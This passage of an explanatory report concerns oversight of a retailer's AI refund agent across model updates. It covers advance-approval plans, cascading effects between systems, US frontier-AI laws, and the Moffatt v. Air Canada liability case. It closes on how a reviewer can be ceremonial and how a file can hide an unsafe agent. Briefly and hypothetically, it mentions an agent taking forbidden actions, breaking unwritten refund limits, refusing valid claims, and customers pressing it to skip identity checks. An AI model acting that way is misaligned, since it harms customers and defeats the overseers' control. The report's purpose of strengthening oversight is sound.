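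However, the approach has weaknesses for agents. A device maker usually controls the change it describes, while the retailer cannot know how next summer's model will differ from today's. It can only describe how it will test the model, and tests miss some problems. A plan can also be so broad that it permits almost anything. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because a company that defines it widely will need fewer assessments later. The FDA can reject an overly broad plan for a medical device, but a retailer would be approving its own plan.

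Updating one AI system can also disrupt another that relies on its output. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets its thresholds according to the risk rating. The maker of the rating system releases an update that follows its approved plan and improves accuracy for elderly patients. Because the ratings shift, the alarm thresholds no longer suit them, and the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The same could happen if the refund agent passed doubtful claims to a separate fraud agent, and the refund agent's new model described those claims in milder words.

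Advance approval could therefore work for an agent whose job, tools and permissions stay the same while its model changes. The plan should include an expiry date and a test of every system that uses the agent's output. Advance approval is poorly suited to an agent that keeps receiving new tools, because each tool creates risks that the plan's tests were not written to find.

### Laws that stop at the developer

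New laws in three US states regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

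These laws mainly address catastrophic harm and don't specify how a retailer should supervise its refund agent. A developer can comply fully even if its new model is slightly worse at counting 30 days from a delivery date. The published frameworks may still help a buyer compare developers, but the deployer still decides on permissions, payment limits, checkpoints and re-testing.

### Who answers for a mistake

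A company that uses an agent to serve customers should expect to be held responsible for what the agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

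This was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers about refunds and not for how it handles them. If the refund agent refuses a valid claim, the retailer still owes the customer the money. Whether the retailer can recover its loss from the agent vendor or the model provider depends mostly on their contracts, and proving whose part failed requires good records.

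### The record for one model update

A deployer should be able to show, for each update, what changed, how it tested the change, what it knew to be wrong, who accepted that, and how it could go back. For a successful update of the refund agent, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated names of the old and new models; reasoning setting; versions of the harness and each tool; hash of the prompt; permissions and payment limits |
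| Kept cases | 187 of 200 passed, up from 184; eight fixed, five broken |
| Fresh cases | 548 of 560 correct, up from 546; plausible change from −1 to +1.7 points |
| Forbidden actions | None in 3,000 shadow requests, and none with 300 customers who pressed the agent to skip the identity check |
| Exceptions | All five broken cases are orders with several parcels; employees handle these until May 31, 2027, and a named engineer owns the fix |
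| Approver | The head of customer operations, by name, who could have refused and did not build the new version |
| Dates | Approved March 8, 2027; 5% of requests from March 9; all requests from March 23 |
| Rollback | Return to the old model until it retires on May 14, then to a second tested model or to employees; last rehearsed March 3 |

Companies will be more tempted to leave the exceptions blank than any other entry. Updates with no known faults are rare, and a blank entry more often means that nobody compared the versions case by case. Each exception needs an end date so that a temporary workaround does not become permanent.

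IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as evidence of oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the event that makes them step in, how problems are escalated, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. IAPP also finds that companies often have rules for keeping records but cannot prove that the rules cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The retailer can check this by asking an employee to find every step of one refund from five months ago.

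### How a complete file can describe an unsafe agent

The agent could do harm even if every entry in that record is true. After handling 3,000 requests without a forbidden action, it could still take one a day. The tests also cover only written rules, so the agent could break an unwritten one, such as the staff's limit on goodwill refunds, thousands of times without a recorded violation.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that approving an agent's software no longer means approving its behavior, because the agent chooses its own steps. This is true of whatever the retailer leaves to the model, but not of limits that the payment tool enforces.

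Telukunta and colleagues also warn of ceremonial oversight, where a reviewer exists on paper but cannot keep up. They propose that the reviewers' capacity, including what their tools add, must match the variety of the agents' behavior at its peak, which a company can test. The retailer could use a simple version that counts only the volume of requests. One employee who takes two minutes per request can review 30 an hour. If a sale pushes escalated refunds to 120 an hour, the file still lists a trained reviewer with the authority to refuse, but three out of four requests either wait or go through without proper review.

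To discover this, an inspector would have to visit during the sale or plant a few refund requests that should be rejected, because reading the file is not enough.
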